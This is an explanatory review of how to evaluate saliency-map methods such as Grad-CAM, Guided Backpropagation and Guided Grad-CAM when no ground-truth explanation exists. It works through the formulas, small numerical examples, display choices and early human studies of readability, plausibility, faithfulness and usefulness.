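# How to evaluate saliency maps for human readability when no ground-truth explanation exists

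## What is a saliency map, and why is there no ground truth for it?

A saliency map is a picture, usually a heatmap over a photograph, that scores each region of the photograph by its supposed importance to a neural network's output. For a photograph that a network labels "husky", the map might be red over the dog's face and blue elsewhere. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might see one next to a model's result for a scan. The algorithm that computes the map is called an attribution method. Dozens exist, and three well-known ones, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, can give visibly different maps for the same network and photograph. Choosing among them is hard because nobody can look up the correct map to compare them with.

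### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and picks a label for it from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. The first layer slides many small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as a slanted edge, and produces a number at every position for how strongly the pattern appears there. These numbers form a grid called a feature map. Each later layer slides its own filters over the feature maps from the layer below, so later filters respond to larger and more complicated things such as fur or ears. The feature maps usually shrink from layer to layer. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last ones typically measure only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, as Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your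 CAM*.

At the top, the network combines the last feature maps into one score per class, written S_c for class *c*. A final step turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(S_c) by the sum of the same expression over all classes. "Husky" can therefore become more probable without any rise in its own score, because the score for "wolf" fell. For this reason, attribution methods usually start from the score rather than the probability.

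Brightening a single pixel slightly may raise the husky score, lower it, or barely change it. The rate of change is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel, and backpropagation computes it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made saliency maps directly from these gradients, to rank the pixels of an image I₀ by their influence on its class score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, the size of each weight would determine the ranking. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near any one image it is approximately one, with weights given by the gradient, w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀. The map gives each pixel the absolute value of its gradient, taking the largest value among the colour channels.

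A pixel in this map is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to mark the object's location, and they entered the method in a 2013 contest for finding objects in photographs. Its error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, which is respectable for a network trained with labels but no bounding boxes. Still, their expectation is a guess about what the network learned. The mathematics doesn't guarantee it, because the gradient can be large on anything that helped the network during training.

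### Why there is no answer key

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow (or a light background at the bottom of the picture) and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

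When this classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", a correct saliency map marks the snow and leaves the dog dark. That map looks broken to someone who knows nothing about the training photographs, because it doesn't mark the muzzle or ears. A map that did mark them would look right to that person, even though it would be wrong.

The viewer has to judge both the model and the map from a single picture. If the map highlights snow, the model may be faulty and the map accurate, or the model may be sound and the map wrong. A map that highlights the object can also mislead, because the viewer may conclude that the model uses the object and so count the map as correct, even though the model may rely on something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this error as confirmation bias.

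Ribeiro and his co-authors could recognise a correct map because they had planted the snow themselves. Nobody is in that position with an ordinary classifier trained on a million photographs. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can draw a box around a target but cannot annotate what a model used, since that evidence is inside the model and may lie partly or wholly outside the box. Localisation metrics, which score how much of a map falls on the annotated object, still use the box as a stand-in for that evidence.

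Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that ground truth for real photographs is "fundamentally ill-defined", and they give two examples. If a species of bird appears in the training photographs only against trees, the network may use the trees as well, in which case the bird's outline is the wrong ground truth. If every X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn the cross, and a user who sees the map highlight it will call the map bad even though it shows what the network learned.

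Even someone who can inspect every weight and activation in a network can't find a ground-truth saliency map, because "which parts of this image mattered?" has more than one reasonable interpretation. Suppose a classifier scores two-pixel images with S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, and one image has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.8. The gradient map marks the first pixel six times as strongly as the second, even though the whole score, 0.4, comes from the second pixel. Another standard method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which reduces the first pixel to zero. Both maps are correct. The gradient shows where a change would have had the most effect, while the product shows where this score came from.

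*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind attribution methods, argues that every method has to assume something, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. When two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually an ill-posed question. Viewers also have different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", which may call for different maps, and finds no consensus on which one a saliency map should answer.

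Some maps are still better than others. For the snow classifier, a map that highlights the muzzle and leaves the snow dark is misleading under any sensible reading of "mattered". Experimenters can detect such gross errors, at least when they know what they planted. But nobody has an answer key detailed enough to grade maps pixel by pixel on real photographs.

### Four qualities of a map

Without a ground truth to compare against, people call a saliency map "good", which can mean at least four things. *Readability* is how easily and consistently a viewer can tell what the map marks. *Plausibility* is how well the map matches what a person would have marked. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the map reflects what the model computed. *Usefulness* is how much the map improves a viewer's measured performance on a stated task.

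In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) made an early version of one of these distinctions. Descriptive explanations track the model as closely as their form allows, while persuasive ones give up some accuracy to suit the user. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many language-processing researchers still conflated plausibility and faithfulness, and that most did not say which one they were testing. Their worst case is a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

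For any two of the four properties, a map can have one without the other. For example, a map with a single bright patch on the snow is readable, because it is clear what the patch marks, but it isn't plausible, because few people asked to point out a wolf would mark the snow.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map can be plausible without being faithful to the network. The experiment replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the network had learned was left. Guided Backpropagation still produced much the same map for an image of a bird, highlighting the areas a person would expect, even though the network could no longer recognise anything.

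A map can also be readable without showing what the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on similar photographs but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. Yet when the researchers put the watermark on test photographs, it stood out strongly in the maps from all five attribution methods they tried (Grad-CAM was not among them), whichever condition the network came from. A viewer therefore cannot tell from these maps whether a network has learned to rely on the watermark. The maps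 may still not be plainly false, because the watermark's edges pass through any network's filters.

A saliency map can also be readable without being useful. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked people to study a set of photographs and then predict a classifier's outputs on new ones. In one of their tests, people who had studied the photographs with Grad-CAM's smooth blobs were right about 54% of the time, compared with about 60% for people who had studied them without maps.

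A plausible explanation can fail to be useful. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. For someone whose job is to catch the model's errors, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer is worse than no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical case for the last pair, faithfulness and usefulness. A system highlights words in a text to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept the correct outputs more often and make better decisions. Yet the highlights do not show how the system reached its output, so better user performance with maps does not prove that the maps are faithful.

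People's judgments of the maps don't prove that the maps are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The argument seems right for ordinary models and fails only where experimenters arranged the evidence in advance, as with the snow.

### Three families and three tiers of evaluation

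*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) sorts existing evaluations into three families. Subjective measures collect people's opinions, typically through questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. Objective measures record how well people perform a task. For example, a participant might look at some maps and estimate what percentage of a class's images the classifier labels correctly, and the researchers compare the estimate with the true figure. Mathematical metrics don't involve human participants. A common one measures how far the class score falls when the pixels that the map ranks highest are removed.

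The families of methods measure different qualities. People's opinions can measure readability and plausibility, and their task performance can measure usefulness. Metrics differ in what they measure. The pixel-removal test is meant to measure faithfulness, while how much of the image the map covers is a rough measure of readability. Overlap with a hand-drawn box comes closest to measuring plausibility, even when its users intend it to measure something else.

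An older scheme, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), sorts evaluations by how close they are to real use. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors using the explanations to diagnose a disease. *Human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and computes a formal proxy, such as how sparse the explanation is. Each type costs less to run than the one before it but is a less direct test of real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard functionally grounded evaluation as most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model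 or proxy being used, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

The two schemes partly overlap. Computed metrics are the same as the functionally grounded tier, but opinions and performance can each come from either of the upper tiers. For example, a radiologist's satisfaction with a map during real diagnostic work is an opinion from an application-grounded study, while an online volunteer's success at predicting a classifier's output is performance from a human-grounded one. Results from one group of users also may not apply to another. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) contrasts the engineers of a self-driving car, who may want a detailed explanation, with its driver, who has no time to read one.

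Studies with people are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a human study of any kind. A keyword search will miss studies that describe their participants in unexpected words, and many of the 18,254 papers may not have proposed a method that needed testing. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers from major conferences that did introduce a method. One in five evaluated it with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

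## How are Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps made?

Like the plain gradient map, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM all start by sending a signal backwards from a class score. Grad-CAM stops at the last feature maps and produces a coarse map of regions. Guided Backpropagation continues to the pixels, with a stricter rule about which signals may pass, and produces a map of fine lines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these two maps together.

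### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, which detects the most complex patterns that the network still ties to positions in the photograph. The fully connected layers that often follow mix all positions together.

To make a map for class *c*, the program runs the network on the photograph and stores the last feature maps, A¹, A² and so on. It then backpropagates from the class score S_c to these feature maps. Every cell now has a gradient, ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where *i* and *j* are its row and column and *k* is the number of its feature map. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map gives that map a single weight:

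αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The saliency map L is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(x, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues included it because cells with negative totals probably belong to other classes in the photograph. When they left it out, the error in a test of locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but a weaker reason to think the map is faithful, since evidence against a class also affects the network's score.

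Grad-CAM generalises an older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM). CAM works only on networks that average each of the last feature maps into one number and then add up those numbers with learned weights. Developers had to rebuild the top layers of any other network and retrain it before they could use CAM. This raised the classification error of VGG-16, a standard classifier, from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

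In a network built for CAM, all cells of a feature map have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map apart from Grad-CAM's ReLU. In other networks, the gradient can vary from cell to cell. A made-up network with two feature maps of four cells each shows the effect of averaging in that case.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average gradient |
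|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A¹, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A¹, gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A², activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| A², gradient | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The weights are 1 and 0, so the Grad-CAM map is 1 × A¹ + 0 × A². It has a 4 in the top-left cell and zeros everywhere else.

The second feature map has disappeared, although it matters to the score. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the score is, apart from a constant, the sum of each activation times its gradient. The top-left cell contributes 4, the top-right cell 6 and the bottom-right cell −2, for a total of 8. Grad-CAM leaves the largest contribution blank because the gradient of 3 cancelled against three gradients of −1, two of them in cells where A² was zero. Real gradients rarely cancel completely, but partial cancellation also weakens a region. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for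 faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) avoids the problem by multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell, which would keep the 6.

A Grad-CAM map looks like a smooth blob because it contains so few numbers. VGG-16's 14-by-14 grid has only 196 values for the whole photograph, one for each square 16 pixels wide. The program enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with gradually changing values. The soft edges come from this enlargement and carry no information about the network. The coarse grid can also lose thin objects, which Selvaraju and colleagues suggest is one reason their maps missed some bicycles.

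### Guided Backpropagation

Most convolutional layers are followed by a ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative. A small change to a negative input doesn't change the output, so ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a unit only if its forward input, x, was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which also requires the signal arriving from the layer above, R, to be positive. The unit passes back R when x > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

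The table below applies the rule to four units. It also includes the "deconvnet", an earlier method that checks only the sign of the signal.

| Forward input | Signal from above | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negative signals come from units that reduce the output under study, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted a picture of what increases it. Their images for the high layers of their network were much sharper than those from either older method. They point out that the result isn't a true gradient. Its values therefore don't measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed.

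According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of Guided Backpropagation, a pixel can stand out only if there is a path from it to the output on which every ReLU unit is active and every derivative is positive. This leaves out some real evidence. If a pixel suppresses a unit that would have lowered the husky score, the pixel raises the score, but Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal at that unit, so the map omits this contribution.

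Guided Backpropagation maps look like line drawings because they have a value for every pixel, and because the signal reaches the pixels through the first layer's filters, many of which respond to edges and other local contrasts. The maps also hardly change with the class. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from the same photograph of a cat and a dog. The two maps were nearly identical, and each showed both animals.

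Guided Backpropagation's rule is probably part of the reason it separates classes poorly. Choosing another class changes the signal that starts at the top, but the photograph alone determines which units are active. The classes therefore differ partly in which signals are negative, and Guided Backpropagation discards those at every ReLU. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the guided rule to compute the gradients inside Grad-CAM, the maps became worse at separating classes, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also found that Guided Backpropagation separated classes least well of the methods they compared, and they left the cause as an open question. Draelos and Carin cite work with a more damaging explanation, that the method partly reconstructs the photograph.

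### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to combine the detail of one map with the class-specificity of the other. The program enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel:

Guided Grad-CAM(x, y) = enlarged L(x, y) × B(x, y)

Here B is the Guided Backpropagation map for the same class.

The made-up network needs an image to go with its feature maps. Let the image measure 4 by 4 pixels, so that each cell of a feature map covers a block of 2 by 2. The first filter adds up the left column of its block and the second filter adds up the right column. The backward signal reaches the pixels from three active cells. The top-left cell of A¹ sends back 1, the top-right cell of A² sends back 3, and the bottom-right cell of A² would send back −1, but the guided rule blocks it. Copying each Grad-CAM cell into its 2-by-2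 block is the simplest way to enlarge that map, and the multiplication then goes as follows:

```
Guided             Enlarged
Backpropagation    Grad-CAM       Product

1  0  0  3         4  4  0  0     4  0  0  0
1  0  0  3         4  4  0  0     4  0  0  0
0  0  0  0         0  0  0  0     0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0         0  0  0  0     0  0  0  0
```

All the detail outside the top-left block is gone, including the strongest line in the Guided Backpropagation map. That line marked the pixels behind the largest contribution to the score. Bilinear enlargement would spread the blob a little into the neighbouring blocks, but its value would be zero in the outermost column, so the line would still vanish.

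Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, so it shows only what appears in both. A region missing from the Grad-CAM map is also missing from the product, however clearly it appears in the Guided Backpropagation map. For a real photograph, the result looks like a patch of line drawing that fades out at the edge of the region highlighted by Grad-CAM.

The fine detail inside the patch is easy to overinterpret. Selvaraju and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they describe as important for predicting that class. The network may well use the stripes, but the lines in the map are poor evidence that it does, because Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same picture when the class is "boxer". Nearly all the information about the class comes from the Grad-CAM blob, which is too coarse to separate a stripe from the fur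 beside it.

### Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad

Grad-CAM's average also gives less weight to patterns that cover a small area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each. Parts of an object activate 15 cells in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and each active cell has a gradient of 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts almost disappear from the result. The same thing can happen when a photograph contains several dogs and one activates a different feature map from the rest.

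Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Writing gᵢⱼ for the gradient of S_c in a cell and ΣAᵏ for the sum of all activations in the feature map, the weight is

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ ReLU(gᵢⱼ), where βᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ² / (2gᵢⱼ² + gᵢⱼ³ ΣAᵏ)

This omits the factor exp(S_c), which is the same for every feature map and cancels when the program rescales the result. The derivation uses the exponential because it needs nonzero second and third derivatives, and a network built from ReLUs has none. The rest of the procedure is the same as in Grad-CAM.

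In the made-up network, the first feature map now gets a weight of 2/3 and the second gets 3/14 instead of 0. The top-left cell of the saliency map is about 2.67, and both right-hand cells are about 0.43, or 16% of the peak. The top-right cell reappears, but it is much fainter than its contribution would justify. The bottom-right cell is equally bright, even though it lowers the score, because one weight still applies to the whole feature map.

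SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, the speckle in plain gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one photograph to another that looked identical to a person, and found that the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply on the way. They reasoned that an average over nearby images would mean more than the value at any one of them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map M_c, repeats this *n* times and averages the results:

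SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

Each time, new noise is drawn from a normal distribution. A standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel value range worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. The procedure works with any gradient-based map, and it also made Guided Backpropagation maps more coherent.

Smilkov and colleagues judged all this by eye. They acknowledge that the speckle might be accurate, with the scattered pixels being central to the network's decision. If so, SmoothGrad makes the map easier to read but less faithful to the network.

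### How display settings change the picture

Before computing a Grad-CAM map and rendering it as an image, a user has to choose a layer. The formulas work at any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps for "tiger cat" located the cat progressively less accurately at shallower layers. Those layers give higher-resolution maps, typically 56 by 56 according to Domeniconi and colleagues, but the maps are noisier and less closely tied to the class. Researchers also tend to apply different attribution methods at different layers, which, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out, skews any comparison between the methods.

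Programs usually rescale a finished map to values from 0 to 1, so its brightest region looks equally bright whether the evidence for the class was strong or negligible. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues used the peak value before rescaling, treating a low peak as a sign that the object was absent.

The colour scale matters even more for pixel-level maps, because a few pixels have far larger values than the rest. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studied images of about a million pixels with three attribution methods, including Guided Backpropagation. When brightness was proportional to the values, only about the top 500 pixels were visible. For a photograph of a fireboat, those pixels accounted for 7.7% of the total attribution. It took around 150,000 pixels to cover 80%.

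The usual remedy is to cap the highest values. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile and warn that a map may otherwise look almost entirely black. In the fireboat picture, the same cap raised the brightness of a moderately important pixel from about 10 to about 50 out of 255, enough to make it visible. However, capping also makes the top 1% of pixels all look alike.

Whoever makes the map also has to decide what to do with negative values. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of everyday objects by ignoring the sign. Gradients can be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are evidence of a ball. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that maps from two very different networks can look similar without the signs.

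Rescaling a map's values can make it look very different without changing how its pixels rank. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8. In the made-up network, this would lift the two right-hand cells from 16% of the peak to about 80%, turning a faint tint into a second hot spot. Any metric that uses only pixel ranking gives both versions the same score.

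Thresholds, which hide everything below a chosen value, can change how two methods compare. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how well maps overlapped with hand-drawn boxes, on a scale from 0 to 1, at three thresholds.

| Threshold, as a share of the peak | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are practically tied with no threshold, but Grad-CAM++ looks far better when the threshold is half the peak value. This is probably because Grad-CAM gives low values to much of the object, and a high threshold removes them.

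Finally, the program lays the colours over the photograph, which can involve many decisions. For example, the plotting code in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) by default separates out the pixels above 75% of the peak, blurs them, and gives them four times the weight of the rest. It then applies a blue-to-red colour scale and blends the result with the photograph in equal parts. This can make scattered pixels look much like a Grad-CAM blob. The overlay also has to be transparent enough for the viewer to recognise the object but opaque enough to show the fainter parts of the map.

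Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines and on-or-off masks, and asked people whether each map matched the object in the photograph. The drawing style had a significant effect on their answers.

Sundararajan and colleagues ran a similar test with five ophthalmologists, who compared different displays of the same attributions for retinal scans. The doctors preferred uncapped maps to capped ones by about two to one. The uncapped maps missed important features more often, but the capped maps highlighted irrelevant features more often. The researchers concluded that their cap (at the 95th percentile, with the lowest 30% of values set to zero) was probably too aggressive. In a separate comparison, the doctors preferred outlines around the important regions to the capped maps, again by about two to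 one. If the displays had been labelled as different attribution methods, the same votes would have looked like evidence that one method was better.

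## What did the first human studies of Grad-CAM and its variants find?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Because a worker's opinion of a map can't be marked right or wrong, the researchers asked questions whose answers they already knew. In one study, workers named the category that a map belonged to. In the other, they judged which of two networks was more reliable, VGG-16 or an older classifier, AlexNet. The researchers had trained both networks further on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

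### Naming the category

For the category study, the researchers picked photographs that contain exactly two labelled categories, such as a person and a horse. They made maps with four methods: Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution (the "deconvnet" method described above), and each of these multiplied by a Grad-CAM map. They applied each method to 90 photograph-category pairs, which produced 360 maps. The 43 workers saw maps without the photographs and answered "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" Each map received nine answers, for a total of 810 per method.

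The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the number out of 810 that it implies.

| | Alone | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% (360) | 61.23% (496) |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% (432) | 60.37% (489) |

Guided Grad-CAM is the top-right entry. An early version of the paper also gave 61.23% for Deconvolution with Grad-CAM, but Selvaraju and colleagues report 60.37% in the final version. Either way, the two combinations score almost the same, although the methods combined with Grad-CAM are nine points apart on their own. The workers seem to have relied mainly on Grad-CAM's contribution.

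Whether 44.44% is a bad score depends on the answer options. In a short workshop version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues state that workers chose between the two categories present in the photograph, so guessing would be right half the time. If all 810 answers were independent guesses, between 377 and 433 of them (46.5% to 53.5%) would be right in about 95% of experiments. Guided Grad-CAM scored well above that range, Deconvolution just inside it, and Guided Backpropagation, at 44.44%, below it.

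But the answers weren't independent, because nine people judged each map and a map that misled one of them probably misled others. If all nine had always agreed, each method would in effect have had only 90 answers, and guessing could easily produce a score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Guided Grad-CAM's score would still be slightly above that range, but Guided Backpropagation's low score could be due to chance. Selvaraju and colleagues give no error bars.

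A true score below chance would be odd for Guided Backpropagation, because its maps for the two categories are nearly identical. A worker who always named the more conspicuous object would be right about one map and wrong about the other, and score 50%. The score could fall lower if workers saw only one map per photograph, usually for the less conspicuous object. The workshop version does describe making maps for one of the two categories, but the full paper describes making them for both. The safest interpretation is that workers couldn't tell which category a Guided Backpropagation map was for.

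Even with Guided Grad-CAM, 39% of the answers were wrong. If workers recognised the right category in a fraction *k* of cases and guessed in the rest, the fraction of correct answers would be k + (1 − k)/2. Setting this equal to 0.6123 gives k ≈ 0.22, so on this crude model workers could read the category off the map in about 22% of cases.

The researchers had chosen the category each map was for, so they could mark the answers without knowing which pixels an ideal map would highlight. This let them measure whether maps for different categories differ in a way that people can recognise. A method that fails this test is not much help to someone who wants to know why a network classified an image as "horse" and not "person".

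A map can pass this test without being faithful to the classifier. A program that ignored the classifier and outlined whichever object it was given would score close to 100%. A faithful map could also fail. If a network recognises horses partly by their riders, a faithful map for "horse" includes the rider, and a worker who answers "person" is marked wrong.

The study did not test plain Grad-CAM. It shows that multiplying a line drawing by a Grad-CAM map makes the drawing easier to identify, but not whether the result is easier to read than the heatmap alone. Testing the heatmap would have required a different task, because the workers didn't see the photographs. Without the photograph, a Guided Grad-CAM map can still look like part of a horse, while a Grad-CAM map is a coloured blob.

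Selvaraju and colleagues did compare plain Grad-CAM with human behaviour elsewhere in the paper. They correlated Grad-CAM maps from a system that answers questions about photographs with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. Over 1,374 question-photograph pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This correlation, which measures plausibility, is better than chance but low.

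The researchers also found Guided Backpropagation maps more aesthetically pleasing than Deconvolution maps, yet workers identified the category less often with Guided Backpropagation (left-hand column of the table). This evidence is weak because the judgment about looks is the researchers' own impression and both scores could come from guessing. Still, choosing the better-looking method would not have helped on this task.

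### Judging which network is more reliable

In the other study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16. VGG-16 is the better classifier, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for photographs that can have several labels) of 79.09 on PASCAL against AlexNet's 69.20. Workers saw one map from each network, along with the category both had predicted, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. Every prediction was correct, so the workers could judge the networks only by their maps. The researchers varied which network they presented as "model 1".

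A score of +1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, and +2 clearly more reliable. The average was +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that people can identify the more accurate network from its maps alone. The task had a right answer, so it tests usefulness more directly than a satisfaction questionnaire would.

However, the workers may have been responding to something other than accuracy. AlexNet's first layer has large filters that move four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's has small filters that move one pixel at a time. This probably gives VGG-16's visualizations finer, cleaner lines, whatever the model has learned. Workers who simply preferred cleaner visualizations would have chosen VGG-16 and appeared to recognize the more accurate model.

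The Guided Backpropagation score makes this explanation more likely. Workers favoured VGG-16 by a full point when they saw Guided Backpropagation maps, which hardly change with the category. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, such maps also hardly changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights. Adding Grad-CAM raised the score by only 0.27 on a scale four points wide. Selvaraju and colleagues compared only one pair of networks, and the more accurate one may also have produced neater maps. A stronger test would use many pairs that share an architecture but differ in accuracy.

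The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by comparing the maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the class score changes when a patch of the photograph is covered. Averaged over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Unlike the human studies, this test included plain Grad-CAM, and its correlation was so close to Guided Grad-CAM's that the fine lines in the guided version add almost nothing to the agreement with occlusion.

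Selvaraju and colleagues take these figures as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. That evidence depends on the occlusion map, which is itself another way of assigning importance, and all the correlations are low. The researchers also expected that more faithful visualisations would typically be harder to interpret. Their results show no sign of this trade-off, since Guided Grad-CAM beats Guided Backpropagation on both human tests and on the correlation.

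### Choosing the map that best describes the object

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a simpler study for Grad-CAM++. They showed 13 people the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 photographs and asked which map best described the object, with ties allowed. Each photograph was worth one point, split in proportion to the 13 answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and ties 84.23, which correspond to 1,426, 729 and 1,095 votes. When people had a preference, they chose Grad-CAM++ about two-thirds of the time.

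The question Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked is about the object, although they presented the votes as a measure of trust in the model. Someone can answer it by checking which map better covers the dog in the photograph, without considering the network. The votes therefore measure plausibility, and the same question would have led people to choose the wrong map for the snow classifier.

Grad-CAM++ was also likely to win this vote because it highlights small parts of an object that Grad-CAM leaves faint. The votes show that people notice and prefer the wider coverage, but not that the network used the extra regions.

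To study trust, researchers would have to ask people for a decision about the network, such as whether to accept its next answer. They could then check whether people relied more on accurate networks than on inaccurate ones. Selvaraju and colleagues' reliability ratings are closer to such a test, since one of the two networks was more accurate than the other.

### Later studies

Few later human studies include Guided Grad-CAM. Researchers more often test its two components, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, separately. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu et al., 2021) covers both components and the plain gradient. The 2025 comparison by Kares and colleagues also includes both components, but not Guided Grad-CAM.

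Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, included plain Grad-CAM in a test much like the earlier one that had left it out. Participants saw a photograph of an animal with four maps, one for each of the network's four highest-scoring classes, and picked the map for the true class. They were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best of the nine methods tested, and 31.7% with the plain gradient, compared with 25% for guessing. None of the nine methods was a guided variant.

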